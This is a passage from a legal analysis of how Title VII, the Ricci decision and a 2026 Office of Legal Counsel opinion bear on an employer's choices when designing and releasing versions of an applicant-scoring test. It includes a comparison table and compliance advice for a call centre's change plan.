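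The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion supports the opposite view, treating even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, choosing version C over version D because C passes more Black applicants would be unlawful, even if C scored everyone by the same formula and had not yet been used. There is some support for this reading in *Ricci*, where the Court treated New Haven's decision as race-based even though the city said it was trying to obey the law. The opinion also cites a federal appeals court decision that applied the same reasoning to sex.

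But the opinion does not discuss the Court's passage on designing a test. Its statement about race-neutral actions relies on a voting-rights decision about government actors and a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. Under the opinion, an employer could be liable for refusing an equally effective version with less impact, and also for adopting it because it has less impact. The Office might answer that employers would rarely be liable for refusing, since on its reading the applicant would have to prove that the alternative had no disadvantage.

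| What the employer does | Under the statute and *Ricci* | Under the 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Adds points or changes the cutoff for one group | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Before release, removes the effect of talking speed because the job doesn't require fast speech | Lawful | Lawful if that is the real reason |
| Before release, picks the equally valid version with the smallest racial gap | Probably lawful, as a choice of design | Intentional discrimination |
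| After release, discards results because too few Black applicants passed | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence | Unlawful, and possibly unconstitutional even with one |

The first reading is better supported for now, because *Ricci* binds the lower courts and the opinion does not. But the risk has grown. According to the law firm Ogletree, on 6 July 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to adopt practices that would eliminate actual or potential adverse impact.

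An employer can reduce its legal risk under both readings by looking for the cause of a gap before choosing a remedy. If version B scores women lower because it rewards long answers, and long answers have nothing to do with the job, the employer has a reason to fix B that doesn't depend on who benefits. It should record that reason before release, along with evidence that the corrected version predicts job performance equally well. If it finds no such fault and two candidate versions differ only in the size of the gap, neither choice is safe under both readings, so the employer needs a lawyer's advice before deciding.

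The call centre's draft change plan already puts its group check before release, when *Ricci* gives the company the most freedom to act. If the ratio is low, reviewing the new version is better than automatically rejecting it, because even with a full year's 2,000 applicants, a version that treated men and women alike would fail the check about 15 per cent of the time. After release, a low ratio should prompt an investigation. The company can correct any fault it finds and rescore everyone affected, but it should not use the plan's rollback rule simply to get a different mix of hires.
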